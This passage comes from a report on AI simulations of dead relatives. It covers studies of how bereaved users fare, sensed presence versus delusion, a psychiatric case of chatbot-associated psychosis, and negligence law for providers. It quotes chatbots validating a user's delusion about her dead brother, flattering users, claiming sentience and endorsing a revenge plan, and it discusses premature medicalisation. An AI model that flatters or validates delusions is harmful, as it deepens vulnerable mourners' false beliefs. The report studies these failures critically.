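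All 16 volunteers said they would use the technology again. This shows that they found the session worthwhile, but people who later become dependent on something also want to use it again. Manning and colleagues did not measure grief before or after the session, and each volunteer took part only once.

Almost all the volunteers worried about what a simulation would do to grieving relatives. One feared that her brother, who was still struggling months after the death, would become addicted to looking for an answer that no reply could give him. Some worried about themselves, including a man who said he might not like who he would become after months of use. *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar hopes and fears among 25 members of the public in Guangdong, who were commenting on the idea and had not been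 recruited as users.

The Colorado results are probably weak evidence about the hardest cases. Ten of the 16 volunteers chose a grandparent, and only two had lost the person within the past year. Nobody had lost a partner or a child. The paper is also inconsistent about whom the woman who spoke of closure had lost, identifying the person variously as her grandmother, mother and sister.

Ordinary users have no operator checking the chatbot's replies. Manning, whose sister died when he was 11, told CU Boulder it was "a very scary thought" to imagine his younger self unsupervised late at night with ChatGPT answering as her.

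### What happens with longer use

The interviews by Li and Lan are more informative about regular use. All 26 participants had talked to a simulation for at least a month, and two had done so for two years. Thirteen had simulated a grandparent and seven a parent. Seventeen had used Doubao, sometimes alongside other products.

Many of them described comfort they had trouble finding elsewhere. One woman told a friend how she felt about her grandfather's death, and the friend replied that she had to move forward. Another felt guilty because she had once thought her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. Talking to the simulation felt like being forgiven, and it helped even though she knew it wasn't real. A third called her simulated grandmother a crutch that could hold her up for a moment.

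The participants put a lot of work into these simulations, choosing which memories to enter, leaving out family secrets and correcting replies that sounded wrong. One man excused the chatbot's poor memory by reasoning that his uncle was old and would forget things. A woman found she was gradually forgetting her father's stern side because she didn't want him to be like that.

One participant showed her simulated grandmother an old photograph, and the chatbot replied with a story about a windy day. In the story, her grandmother told her to wear her scarf, but she wrapped it around her grandmother's neck instead. She could not tell whether she had forgotten this or the chatbot had made it up, and she could no longer ask her grandmother, the only other person who would have been there. This is more worrying than Rebecca Nolan's experience, because Nolan knew that her father's camping trip had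 never happened.

Others said that talking to the simulation strengthened their real memories, so the effect varies. Li and Lan also found that the simulation's mistakes reminded people they were talking to software and led them to distance themselves from it. If so, better models could make simulations riskier by giving users fewer such reminders.

The early study by Xygkou and colleagues suggests that some of these patterns do not depend on recent technology. Nine of its ten participants were men, and most were Americans. One had programmed his own chatbot to simulate his father. The other nine used Replika or Project December, a service built on the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. In all, five used a chatbot at least partly to simulate the person they had lost. One of these five had been distant from his father and wanted to see how a more open conversation might have gone. The simulated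 father offered to pray for him, which touched him because his real father would have done the same.

These early users often acknowledged the chatbots' limits. A woman who simulated her father said talking to friends and family had been more effective than the chatbot. She valued it because it spared them from hearing the same things over and over. A man whose fiancée had died eight years earlier warned that someone in acute grief might use such a tool in a way that harmed them.

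Reddit posts give a rough idea of how unusual simulations of the dead are on companion apps. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 22,374 posts and comments from the main Character.AI forum. The model labelled 235 (1.05%) as being about chatbots that represented a dead person or pet, and 19.81% as being about emotional attachment, which included comfort during bad times as well as addiction.

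Both percentages may be too high. In a check on 400 posts, the model labeled 74 as describing emotional outcomes, while human coders labeled 33. The figures also count posts, not users, and someone who talks to a simulation of a dead girlfriend may not want to tell strangers about it. People in the discussion disagreed about the practice. Some compared it to talking at a graveside, and one found a simulation of a dead child disgusting. Another warned a grieving man that the chatbot's personality could eclipse his memory of his girlfriend, and he might "lose her twice".

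### Whether a simulation reduces autonomy

In *The Ethics of 'Deathbots'*, Lindemann (2022) gives this warning a philosophical basis. She argues that simulations of the dead can reduce a mourner's autonomy, the ability to act on one's own needs and wishes.

Her argument starts from the idea that grief usually turns an outer relationship into an inner one. After a grandmother dies, her granddaughter's bond with her gradually becomes a comforting inner presence that the granddaughter can't easily lose. If the granddaughter talks to a simulation every night instead, part of the bond stays outside her, in a company's software. She may then feel that she can't delete the chatbot without losing her grandmother, and this fear gives the company power over her. For example, the company could raise the price or have the simulated grandmother recommend products such as T-shirts.

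Lindemann also thinks simulations may hold mourners between two worlds, one in which the person is alive and one in which they are dead. Mourners know the person is dead but can keep pretending otherwise. In a later comment quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Would You Chat With an A.I. ‘Ghost’ of a Deceased Loved One?* (2026), she called this the crucial danger, because people "don't need to adjust to a world without this person".

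Lindemann acknowledged that she had no evidence on how simulations affect grief, but some users have since reported experiences that closely fit her account. Nolan felt that her father had moved out of her and into a computer, which is almost exactly what Lindemann predicted. Chen said that her chatbot made her cling harder to the past.

Other reports are evidence against this. The man who simulated his fiancée told Xygkou and colleagues that he used the chatbot to refresh his memory of her and reconnect with the part of her that lived on in him. Talking to it seems to have strengthened his inner bond with her. Many of Li and Lan's interviewees were wary of relying too much on their simulations and tried to keep some distance from them.

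These studies don't show how often Lindemann is right, because their samples are small and the participants chose to take part. Li and Lan recruited online and warn that this may have attracted people who were already comfortable with new technology. They also required a month's use, which excluded anyone who tried a simulation once and hated it. But people who were ashamed of their use or consumed by it may have been equally unlikely to volunteer, so the bias could run in either direction.

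Researchers could test this directly by asking regular users to stop using the chatbot for a few weeks, then seeing whether they managed to and whether they kept their sense of the dead person. The interviews mostly record what people say while they can still go back to the chatbot.

Lindemann's argument is convincing against advertising, price rises and guilt appeals in a dead person's voice, but less convincing against the user's bond with the simulation. A widow may depend on her husband's letters or on weekly visits to his grave, and few people would say that this makes her less free. A simulation differs because a company controls it and profits when she returns.

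Lindemann suggests treating simulations of the dead as medical devices. Companies would have to test them for safety and benefit, and people with prolonged grief disorder would use them under professional supervision. She points to a Korean mother who felt able to say goodbye to her daughter after a single scripted meeting in virtual reality.

Testing seems reasonable for anything sold as a treatment. But the rule would exclude everyone newly bereaved, who cannot yet have the diagnosis, as well as the man who talked to his simulated father for three or four weeks and found it "strangely therapeutic". The present evidence is too weak to justify denying him those conversations or to show that they were safe.

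### The second loss

A company can change or withdraw a chatbot at any time. For a bereaved user this can be a second loss, either of a companion that helped them through the death or of something that sounded like the person who died.

The best-documented case of an abrupt change is Replika's removal of erotic role-play in February 2023, after which users complained that their companions had become cold, hollow or "lobotomized". De Freitas describes a study that compared Reddit posts from before and after this change with posts about OpenAI's move from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Users disliked both updates, but the posts about Replika showed more sadness, more signs of poor mental health and more talk of having lost the companion altogether. In both groups, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show poor mental health and to long for the old version.

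People who are upset are more likely to post, so these studies can't measure what share of users suffered. They also cover users in general rather than mourners in particular. The closest to direct evidence about mourners comes from one participant in the study by Xygkou and colleagues, who had used Replika as a friend after his stepfather died. When it began to answer strangely, he felt very frustrated because he still wanted to talk to it, but he did not describe this as grief.

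Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, use the idea of ambiguous loss to explain why losing a companion chatbot can be hard to get over. In an ambiguous loss, someone is neither fully present nor fully gone, as when a relative goes missing. After an update, a companion can keep its name and picture but no longer seem like itself. In posts from five Reddit communities, they found that users who thought the change could be undone got caught up in repeated attempts to fix it. Users who had ended the relationship themselves showed a greater sense of closure. That might be because choosing the ending helps, or because people leave when they are ready.

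The largest known sudden shutdown of AI companions happened in China in 2026. Rules that took effect on July 15 forbid AI companions to "induce emotional dependence or addiction", according to CNA's *'Like my lover'* (2026). Doubao and Alibaba's assistant Qwen dropped their companion features the same day. Qwen's closed at once, but Sixth Tone reported that Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app, Maoxiang, before permanently deleting them on October 15. Doubao already hosted more than 8 million custom characters in May 2024.

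ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes Li Linlin, 24, who cried for days after losing an AI boyfriend. She had exchanged about 700,000 words with it over two years and never got to say goodbye. Another user, Chen, paid to have her ex-boyfriend's character rebuilt on a different platform, but it never felt the same.

Both outlets report that some of the companions were recreations of dead relatives. Neither describes anyone who lost one of these recreations, though such people must exist. Most of the users Li and Lan interviewed had relied on Doubao, and any who had used its companion feature to recreate a dead grandparent would have had to move the simulation or lose it.

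The closures expose a problem with rules against emotional dependence. Stopping new users from forming a bond may protect them, but cutting off people who already depend on a chatbot causes the distress that makes dependence harmful. A regulator could close a feature to new users first and give existing users much longer to leave.

Chen Yu, who studies AI companionship at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Sixth Tone that platforms should give users ways to mourn, save their memories and move their characters elsewhere. Poonsiriwong and colleagues go further and propose designing the ending from the start. One of their prototypes is a cloud-shaped companion that the user knows will have a limited lifespan. Their other designs mark role-play clearly as fiction, set goals for the user's own life and encourage the user to apply what they have learned to relationships with people. These prototypes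 are meant for discussion, and companies would still have to find out whether they work.

A fixed lifespan may not suit a simulation of the deceased. A cloud with a known lifespan might make a gentle companion, but a simulated husband who fades away on schedule could make his widow relive his death. Labelling a conversation as fiction may not work either, since the Colorado volunteers quickly started calling a narrator "grandpa".

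Simpler measures carry less risk. A provider could give months of notice, let the user choose when to have a last conversation, and make sure the chatbot doesn't beg her to stay. It could also give her a complete copy of her conversations with the simulation, which she could keep like old letters and which no later update could change.

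## Sensing the dead, and when unusual beliefs become delusions

Many mourners see, hear or feel the person who died, even without a chatbot. A widow may smell her husband's cigars in an empty room, or hear him call her name from the kitchen. These experiences are often called sensed presence. A chatbot that treated them as symptoms would alarm many healthy people. But a chatbot that agrees with whatever a mourner writes could help turn a passing idea into a delusion, a fixed belief that someone holds despite strong evidence against it and that their culture does not share.

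### How common sensed presence is

*Sensory and Quasi-Sensory Experiences of the Deceased in Bereavement* (Kamp, Steffen and colleagues, 2020) reviews decades of research on bereaved people, none of it involving chatbots. Depending on the study, between 47 and 82% of bereaved people have sensed the person who died at least once. In one of the earliest surveys, Dewi Rees, a family doctor, interviewed 293 widowed people in Wales. He found that 39% had felt their spouse's presence, 14% had seen them, 13% had heard them and 3% had felt their touch. The most common experience is a feeling that the person is near, which Ratcliffe (2020) argues may involve no sight or sound.

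Estimates of how many bereaved people sense the dead vary so much because researchers ask different questions, and some recruit through advertisements that attract people who have had these experiences. *Prevalence, phenomenology and characteristics of sensory experiences of a deceased spouse* (Steffen, Kamp and colleagues, 2021) found a rate of 42% among 310 older adults six to ten months after their spouse died. *Description and Impact of Encounters With Deceased Partners or Spouses* (Penberthy, 2023) cites estimates of 80 to 85% in the first year of bereavement, and of up to 90% among widowed people in some cultures that encourage such experiences. For widowed people in Western countries, 40 to 50% seems a reasonable working figure.

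Kamp and colleagues conclude that the vast majority of these experiences are benign. *The phenomenology and impact of hallucinations concerning the deceased* (Elsaesser, Roe and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 991 people who had had such an experience. Of these, 73% said it had brought them comfort and emotional healing, and only 12% said it made the person's absence more painful. The respondents came largely from talks and online forums about contact with the dead, so they were probably more enthusiastic than most mourners. By their own recollection, 69% believed in life after death before the experience and 93% did after it. A single vivid experience can apparently change someone's beliefs without making them ill.

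People who sense the dead also tend to be more anxious, depressed and lonely than other bereaved people. One study in the review found that they had more symptoms of prolonged grief four years after the death. Perhaps those who miss someone most are the most likely to sense them, but researchers have not established this. *A longitudinal study of sensory and quasi sensory experiences following bereavement* (Hewson, 2025) summarises later research that points to higher rates of traumatic loss among people who have these experiences.

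Psychosis is a state in which someone loses touch with reality, often through delusions, hallucinations or disordered thinking. In 2020, Kamp and colleagues knew of no study that had directly examined its relationship to sensed presence. Later work has only partly filled the gap. For *Occurrence and phenomenology of hallucinations in the general population*, Linszen, de Boer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 10,448 people online. Of those who answered questions about delusions, 7% were nearly or fully convinced of a delusional idea, compared with 13% of those who had hallucinated in the past week. But only 149 participants described a hallucination of someone who had died, and the published figures do not show whether they were more likely to have delusions. *The Phenomenology of Bereavement*, a 2025 review by Silva, Rodrigues and colleagues, still called the research limited.

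### Presence, belief, make-believe and delusion

A user who types "Grandpa talked to me last night" may have sensed his presence, may belong to a religion in which the dead visit the living, may have been playing along with a simulation of him, or may be deluded.

| | Example | How firmly the person believes it | Who shares the belief | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensed presence | A mourner in a car felt a dead man beside her, "as if he was sitting next to me" | Often tentatively | Many others have felt the same, but few mention it | Comfort, sometimes with sadness afterwards |
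| Religious belief in contact | A Catholic Mexican-American family regards a dead relative as a guardian angel | Firmly | Family and fellow believers | Comfort, or fear where tradition warns against the dead |
| Deliberate make-believe | A man excuses his simulated uncle's poor memory because his uncle was old | Not at all, since he knows it is software | Anyone who joins in | Comfort while it lasts |
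| Delusion | A woman becomes convinced that her dead brother left a digital self for her to find through ChatGPT | Firmly, against the evidence | Nobody around her | Agitation and admission to hospital |

Several criteria help to separate unusual beliefs from delusions, but each fails in some cases. Most clinicians look first for fixity. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Psychiatric Association's definition of delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". By that test alone, many devout people would be deluded, so clinicians also ask whether a belief fits the person's culture. For example, Taoist mourners in Hong Kong sometimes expect a dead relative to return as an insect, but a chatbot may not have been told that the user is Taoist.

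A belief can fit a person's culture without belonging to an organised religion. *Bereaved Individuals Attempts to Explain Their Unexplainable Experiences* quotes a mourner who said the deceased had come to thank them for arranging for the deceased's children to meet. Many people would find this strange, but it is a familiar kind of belief and doesn't require the mourner to do anything dangerous.

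Distress is a poor guide to whether someone is delusional. *Consequences of Unexplained Experiences in the Context of Bereavement* (Mäkikomsi, Terkamo-Moisio and colleagues, 2021) analysed 408 accounts from 181 bereaved people and found that unexplained experiences could improve or worsen well-being. A healthy widow may be frightened because she thinks that hearing her late husband means she is going mad, while someone with a delusion of grandeur may feel wonderful.

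Loss of function is a more useful sign of delusion, but grief alone can keep someone from working or sleeping for weeks. The loss is stronger evidence when the belief itself causes it, as when someone stays up all night looking for hidden messages from a dead brother. Linszen and colleagues found that among people in the general population who had recently heard things that weren't there, only 10% were nearly or fully convinced the sounds were real, and only 13% said the experience affected their daily life at least somewhat.

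Kamp and colleagues also describe a more everyday check on reality. People who sense a dead person's presence generally know that the person has died and that others may not perceive them. A user who insists that her dead husband is alive and on his way home is probably in serious trouble. But someone can know that a person is dead and still have delusions about them.

Chatbots may make another everyday check less useful. Someone who hears a voice can turn round and see that nobody is there, but a message from a simulated brother stays on the screen, where the person can reread it or show it to a friend. They then have to work out where the words came from, which is harder to settle by looking. This is an inference from how chatbots differ from a sensed presence, and nobody has tested it on mourners.

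### The case of Ms. A

The closest thing to direct evidence is *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), a case report from psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco. It describes Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis or mania. She took the antidepressant venlafaxine for depression and anxiety, and the stimulant methylphenidate for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. She had worked with language models and understood how they functioned, though she had never used a chatbot. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier.

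After 36 hours without sleep while on call, she began using GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. Some of her questions were mundane, but she also tried to find out whether her brother had left behind an AI version of himself that she was "supposed to find".

She spent another sleepless night giving the chatbot more details about her brother and telling it to use "magical realism energy" to unlock what he had left behind. ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace him and that nobody could download his whole mind. But it also listed many traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life", so she could build an AI that sounded like him.

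As she became more certain, the chatbot assured her that she wasn't crazy and wrote, "You're at the edge of something." It then described an unlocked door that was waiting for her to knock in the right rhythm.

A few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and confused, speaking fast and jumping between ideas. She believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Doctors stopped the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics in turn. The delusions went away on the third, cariprazine, and she went home after seven days. The diagnosis was "unspecified psychosis", with bipolar disorder still to be ruled out.

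Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted her earlier medication. She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler, and asked it for a form of therapy. By then her account had moved to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate".

Three months after the first episode, she slept badly during air travel and again came to believe she was in contact with her brother. She also thought ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone. She recovered on cariprazine and left hospital after three days, planning to use ChatGPT only for work.

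Pierre told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that Ms. A's idea of communicating with her brother arose only during the night of heavy chatbot use, with "no precursor". That makes the case more troubling, but she had brought the search for a hidden AI version of him to ChatGPT herself. The chatbot then encouraged the search, and over the night its replies increasingly supported her belief that he had left a digital trace.

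Several other causes could account for much of what happened:

- **Lack of sleep.** She had lost sleep before both episodes, and long periods without sleep can contribute to psychosis or mania in some people.
- **Stimulants.** She was taking methylphenidate before the first episode and had restarted it before the second.
- **A mood disorder.** She had a history of depression, and her doctors thought she might have had a manic psychosis.
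- **Magical thinking.** By her own account, she had been prone to it for a long time.

These causes overlapped with her use of the chatbot. She lost the first night's sleep to the long shift, but she spent the second night talking to ChatGPT. A chatbot that keeps an exhausted person talking until morning can add to the sleep loss that makes psychosis more likely, whatever it says about the dead.

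A safeguard that looked only for recent deaths would have missed Ms. A, Daskalov and Nolan, who all turned to chatbots years after the deaths they were grieving. Ms. A's messages were much more informative than the date of the death. One of them, according to Live Science, read "Help me talk to him again".

### How a wish could become a conviction

Many researchers suspect that chatbots' sycophancy is to blame for users' delusions. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose that a user's existing vulnerabilities interact with a chatbot's sycophancy and its tendency to make things up.

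For a mourner, this might begin with an ordinary wish. A sleepless woman who misses her brother asks a chatbot whether he could have left some part of himself online. The chatbot answers seriously, with a few facts that keep the possibility open. She reads this as a sign that she may be right, so her next question assumes a little more, and the chatbot answers it without challenging the assumption. After several hours, she has a long record of what looks like independent support for her own idea. If a friend doubts it, she can ask the chatbot why the friend doesn't understand.

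Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a mathematical model of this loop. A simulated user starts undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round she tells the chatbot which claim she is leaning toward, and the chatbot mentions one piece of evidence. Each piece has a three in five chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic chatbot picks whatever best supports the claim she just stated, and makes evidence up if it has to.

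The user's only mistake is to assume that the chatbot is impartial. She correctly applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If the chatbot were impartial, evidence for the false claim would be 1.5 times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false (3/5 divided by 2/5), so each reply supporting it multiplies her odds on the claim by 1.5. Twelve more replies for the claim than against it take her from even odds to about 130 to 1, or just over 99% certainty.

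Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Simulated users hardly ever became 99% certain of the false claim when the chatbot was impartial, but half did when every reply was sycophantic. Even one sycophantic reply in ten raised the rate significantly. The researchers cite an estimate that 50 to 70% of replies from leading models are sycophantic. A chatbot that made up claims at random did less harm, because its errors did not follow the user's beliefs.

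Restricting the chatbot to true statements and warning the user that it might be sycophantic both helped, but neither solved the problem. A chatbot limited to true statements could still select the ones that suited the user.

The first result closely fits Ms. A's conversation with ChatGPT that night. Her brother had left traces online, and people can build chatbots that sound like the dead. ChatGPT's warnings were also accurate. Much of what it told her would have passed a check for factual errors, though not the line about the door.

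The model shows that such a loop is possible but does not measure how often people fall into one. Its simulated user starts at even odds, while most people would strongly doubt that a dead brother had hidden a digital self for them to find. Real people may also notice when a chatbot keeps making the same point, and they have relatives who disagree with them. However, the simulated user voices each claim in proportion to how strongly she believes it. A mourner who longs for contact would probably voice the hopeful claim more often than that, and a sycophantic chatbot would then confirm it more often.

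*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) divides the process into phases and describes the user cutting off other viewpoints and treating the chatbot as a sole confidant as the belief hardens. Bereavement could speed this up if the person who died was the one who used to tell the user that such ideas were nonsense.

The behaviour that the theory requires is common in real conversations. Moore and colleagues analysed 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 people who said chatbot use had harmed them. Most of the messages were sent to or from GPT-4o. At least 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way, and in 37.5% the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had some grand significance. In the three messages after a user treated the chatbot as a person, the chatbot was more likely than usual to claim or imply that it was sentient.

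One man in the study believed an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, and he wanted to kill people there in return. The chatbot suggested he try to resurrect her first and take revenge afterwards if he still wanted to. He was grieving for a chatbot, not a person, but the reply shows how a chatbot can accept both a mourner's wish to bring someone back and the dangerous belief attached to it.

These were some of the worst known cases, and the study had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. Such users may get just as much flattery. *AI Psychosis* (2026) offers somewhat better evidence that the replies matter. It found that delusion-related language increased substantially less over a conversation when the chatbot adjusted its replies to signs of delusion in the user's messages. But this result is about language, and people can write strange things without believing them.

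### Whether chatbots only supply the theme

The alternative view is that people become psychotic for other reasons and their delusions then incorporate whatever technology is around. A 1919 paper described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them, and later patients had delusions about radio, television and the internet. Akanksha Dadlani, a psychiatrist at Stanford, made this argument about Ms. A to Live Science.

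Her relapse supports this explanation. Pierre and colleagues report that ChatGPT, now running a model she found harder to manipulate, did little to encourage her second set of delusions, but that she had again lost sleep and was taking the same stimulant. If sleep loss and stimulants were enough to cause delusions the second time, they may have been enough the first time. However, she had also stopped taking her antipsychotic, and she was returning to a belief about her brother that she had already formed. The relapse therefore can't show whether she would have formed that belief without the first night's conversation.

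Some cases must also be coincidental. According to the Pulitzer Center, OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users, or 0.07%, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI says the estimate is uncertain. Among 800 million people, many would become psychotic in any given month even if chatbots had no effect.

Heavy chatbot use could be an early symptom. Karthik Sarma, one of Ms. A's doctors, has a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic, and nobody thinks the showers cause the mania. López González reports in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that Sarma thinks chatbot use might be a symptom of this kind, a trigger in people who would otherwise have stayed well, or a factor that makes an illness start sooner or become more severe.

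Pierre and colleagues reply that a television doesn't respond to its viewer. A man who thinks a newsreader is sending him messages has to supply all the messages himself. ChatGPT gave new material to Ms. A, answered her doubts and told her she wasn't crazy.

The largest collection of cases so far is consistent with both views. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that users and their relatives had sent to a support group. Clinicians judged that 102 reports described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in about half of those. Only 6% of all reports mentioned an earlier diagnosis of a psychotic disorder, but respondents were not systematically asked about this. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious (46% of the reports with delusions), followed by religious beliefs (18%)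 and mystical beliefs about technology (17%).

The dates when harm began clustered between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on earlier chats and acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. The timing suggests these changes may have contributed, but chatbot use and press coverage were also growing. Everyone in the sample had chosen to report harm, and the two raters agreed only moderately on which reports described delusions.

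Morrin and colleagues did not code for bereavement, and none of their seven themes is contact with the dead. Any cases like Ms. A's would be counted among the religious and mystical ones. Moore and colleagues also mention a study of psychiatric case notes that found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed them, but don't report how many were grieving.

A few published cases involve supposed contact with unseen beings, though not with someone the user was mourning. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues describe a 29-year-old woman with no psychiatric history who asked ChatGPT whether it could reach other planes of reality, like a Ouija board. It replied that "the guardians" were responding, and she came to believe that one of them was her true partner.

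*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who asked a chatbot about past lives and ancestral practices. Its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers, and she later heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. She also had a fever, confusion and a week of total insomnia, so a physical illness may have been largely responsible.

This evidence best fits the view that chatbots aggravate an illness that has other causes. Sleep loss and stimulants probably explain much of why Ms. A became psychotic that week. The conversation better explains why she became convinced of this particular belief, and perhaps why it took only a night. A delusion that promises contact with a dead brother also gives the person a strong reason to stay awake and keep typing.

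According to *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), reported cases of AI-associated psychosis usually involve delusions without hallucinations. Sensed presence in ordinary grief is close to the opposite, a perception that usually comes without any false belief. A chatbot could conceivably turn that perception into a delusion if a widow who felt her husband in the room asked whether it was really him and the chatbot enthusiastically said yes. No published case follows that path, but the circumstances are common enough for a provider to plan for it.

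Chat logs matched with medical records could show whether a belief appeared before or after the chatbot endorsed it. Sarma and Pierre are planning such a study with researchers at Stanford.

### How chatbots respond to delusional users

Researchers have begun testing models on long conversations, because a single alarming message is easier to recognise than a gradual decline. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 excerpts from the real conversations of 18 users who had experienced delusions. They gave each model the conversation up to a given message and had another model score its next reply.

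The chatbots in the original conversations had shown delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be sentient, in 86% of replies. GPT-5.4 did so in 16%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 64% and a version of Grok 4.20 in 70%. Comparing these rates with 86% exaggerates the progress, because the researchers had picked out conversations that went badly. When they ran GPT-4o again on the same material, its rate was 50%. Going from 50% to 16% is a large improvement, but OpenAI also made the model that scored the replies, and its scores agreed only moderately with those of human raters.

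Every additional 100 messages of conversation history raised GPT-5.4's rate of delusional behaviour by about four percentage points, even after adjusting for what the chatbot had said in those messages. A mourner who has talked to the same companion every night for months is therefore at greater risk than someone who asks a new chatbot the same question.

*"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier 116-turn test that found a similar mix of safer and riskier models. 404 Media reported that GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini carried the highest risks, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did better.

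A chatbot can recognise that a user is unwell and still fail to respond protectively. For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a month, from an invented user who was stressed, isolated and short of sleep. Claude's 4.5 models began describing his state in clinical terms between days 3 and 6, and soon urged him to take a break from the chatbot. The two GPT-5.1 models began using clinical terms on days 7 and 14 but never suggested that he take a break from them. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Gemini 2.5 models never raised the possibility of illness. Each model had only one conversation, so small differences between them mean little.

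None of these tests scores how a model responds to claims of contact with the dead. The test by Nicholls and colleagues centered on the delusion that reality is a computer simulation. The invented user in the 30-day script became suspicious of technology, including the chatbot. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) sorts beliefs into emotional dependence, sentient AI and spiritual or messianic ideas. Companies have also released newer models since the latest of these tests.

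A claim about a dead relative is harder to judge than a claim that the universe is a simulation, because it is often harmless. Sterna and colleagues criticised Claude Haiku 4.5 for "premature medicalization" after it began using clinical language on day 3, even though its invented user was becoming psychotic. The same tendency could lead a model to tell a widow to see a psychiatrist because she felt her husband's hand on her shoulder. A useful test would include messages like hers alongside messages like Ms. A's, and count both needless alarms and missed delusions as failures.

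## What a duty of care is and what the law asks of chatbot providers

A duty of care is a legal duty to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. It is one part of negligence, the claim that someone's carelessness injured another person. None of the main companion-chatbot laws requires extra care because a user is bereaved, so a grieving user who thought a chatbot had harmed her would probably have to sue for negligence or product liability.

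### The elements of negligence

In England and the United States, a person suing for negligence has to prove four things: that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person or company would have taken, that the breach caused harm, and that the harm counts as damage, a kind of loss that courts compensate. The claim fails if any of these is missing, however badly the defendant behaved.

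Whether there is a duty of care depends largely on whether the harm was foreseeable. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman said she had fallen ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a decomposed snail in it. A friend had bought the drink, so she had no contract with anyone. The House of Lords held that a manufacturer must still take reasonable care not to injure people it can foresee using its product. Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable company would have recognised a real risk of that kind of harm to that kind of person, even if the company did not predict the exact accident.

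People usually have no legal duty to prevent harm, even if they foresee it. In most of the United States and in England, a stranger has no duty to rescue a drowning man. Courts make exceptions for special relationships, in which one side depends on the other or is under its control. Schools must protect their pupils, for example, and jails must protect their prisoners. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person.

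The same court refused to extend this duty to people who offer comfort without being therapists. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a young man who had killed himself sued the pastors who had counselled him. The court held that the pastors had no general duty to prevent his suicide by sending him to a psychiatrist.

*Nally* could help a chatbot company. If a pastor who talks to a suicidal man face to face owes him no such duty, it is hard to see why a company owes more to a widow who chats with its software. But the parents in *Nally* complained mainly about what the pastors had failed to do. A widow could complain about something the company's product did, such as sending messages that begged her not to log off, and that claim would not require a special relationship.

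### Other duties that resemble it

Lawyers often combine negligence with other claims, and commentators sometimes use "duty of care" loosely for all of them.

| Claim | What the user must show | Fit with a companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company was careless and this injured her | Possible, but causation is hard to prove |
| Product liability | The product was defective and this injured her, even if the company was careful | Uncertain, because software may not count as a product |
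| Breach of fiduciary duty | Someone who had to put her interests first failed to do so | Poor, because companies rarely owe this duty to ordinary customers |
| Breach of a clinician's duty | A professional fell below the standard of the profession | Poor, unless the company offers treatment |

Under product liability, a user would not have to establish what a company's engineers knew and decided. However, *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically viewed software as a service, so they may not extend strict liability to language models.

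A fiduciary duty is the kind a trustee owes a beneficiary or a lawyer owes a client. It would best protect mourners from commercial pressure, because the company could not have a simulated grandmother recommend products for the company's benefit. Under negligence law, the company would be liable for such a recommendation only if it caused an injury. But a user's trust in a company, or even love for its chatbot, does not normally make the company a fiduciary.

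Plaintiffs have also argued that OpenAI in effect practises psychotherapy without a licence, because ChatGPT uses clinical empathy. They made this claim in a suit over the death of a ChatGPT user named Shamblin. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) describes the suit and calls the claim unconventional. If the claim succeeded, it could apply to far more than suicide cases, since most chatbots respond with empathy when a user mentions a death.

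### One widow's claim

Suppose Margaret, who is 68, tells a companion chatbot in January that her husband has died. The chatbot stores this and asks about him most evenings. In March she starts skipping Sunday lunch with her daughter. By June she rarely answers the phone, and in October a doctor diagnoses severe depression. She sues the company that runs the chatbot.

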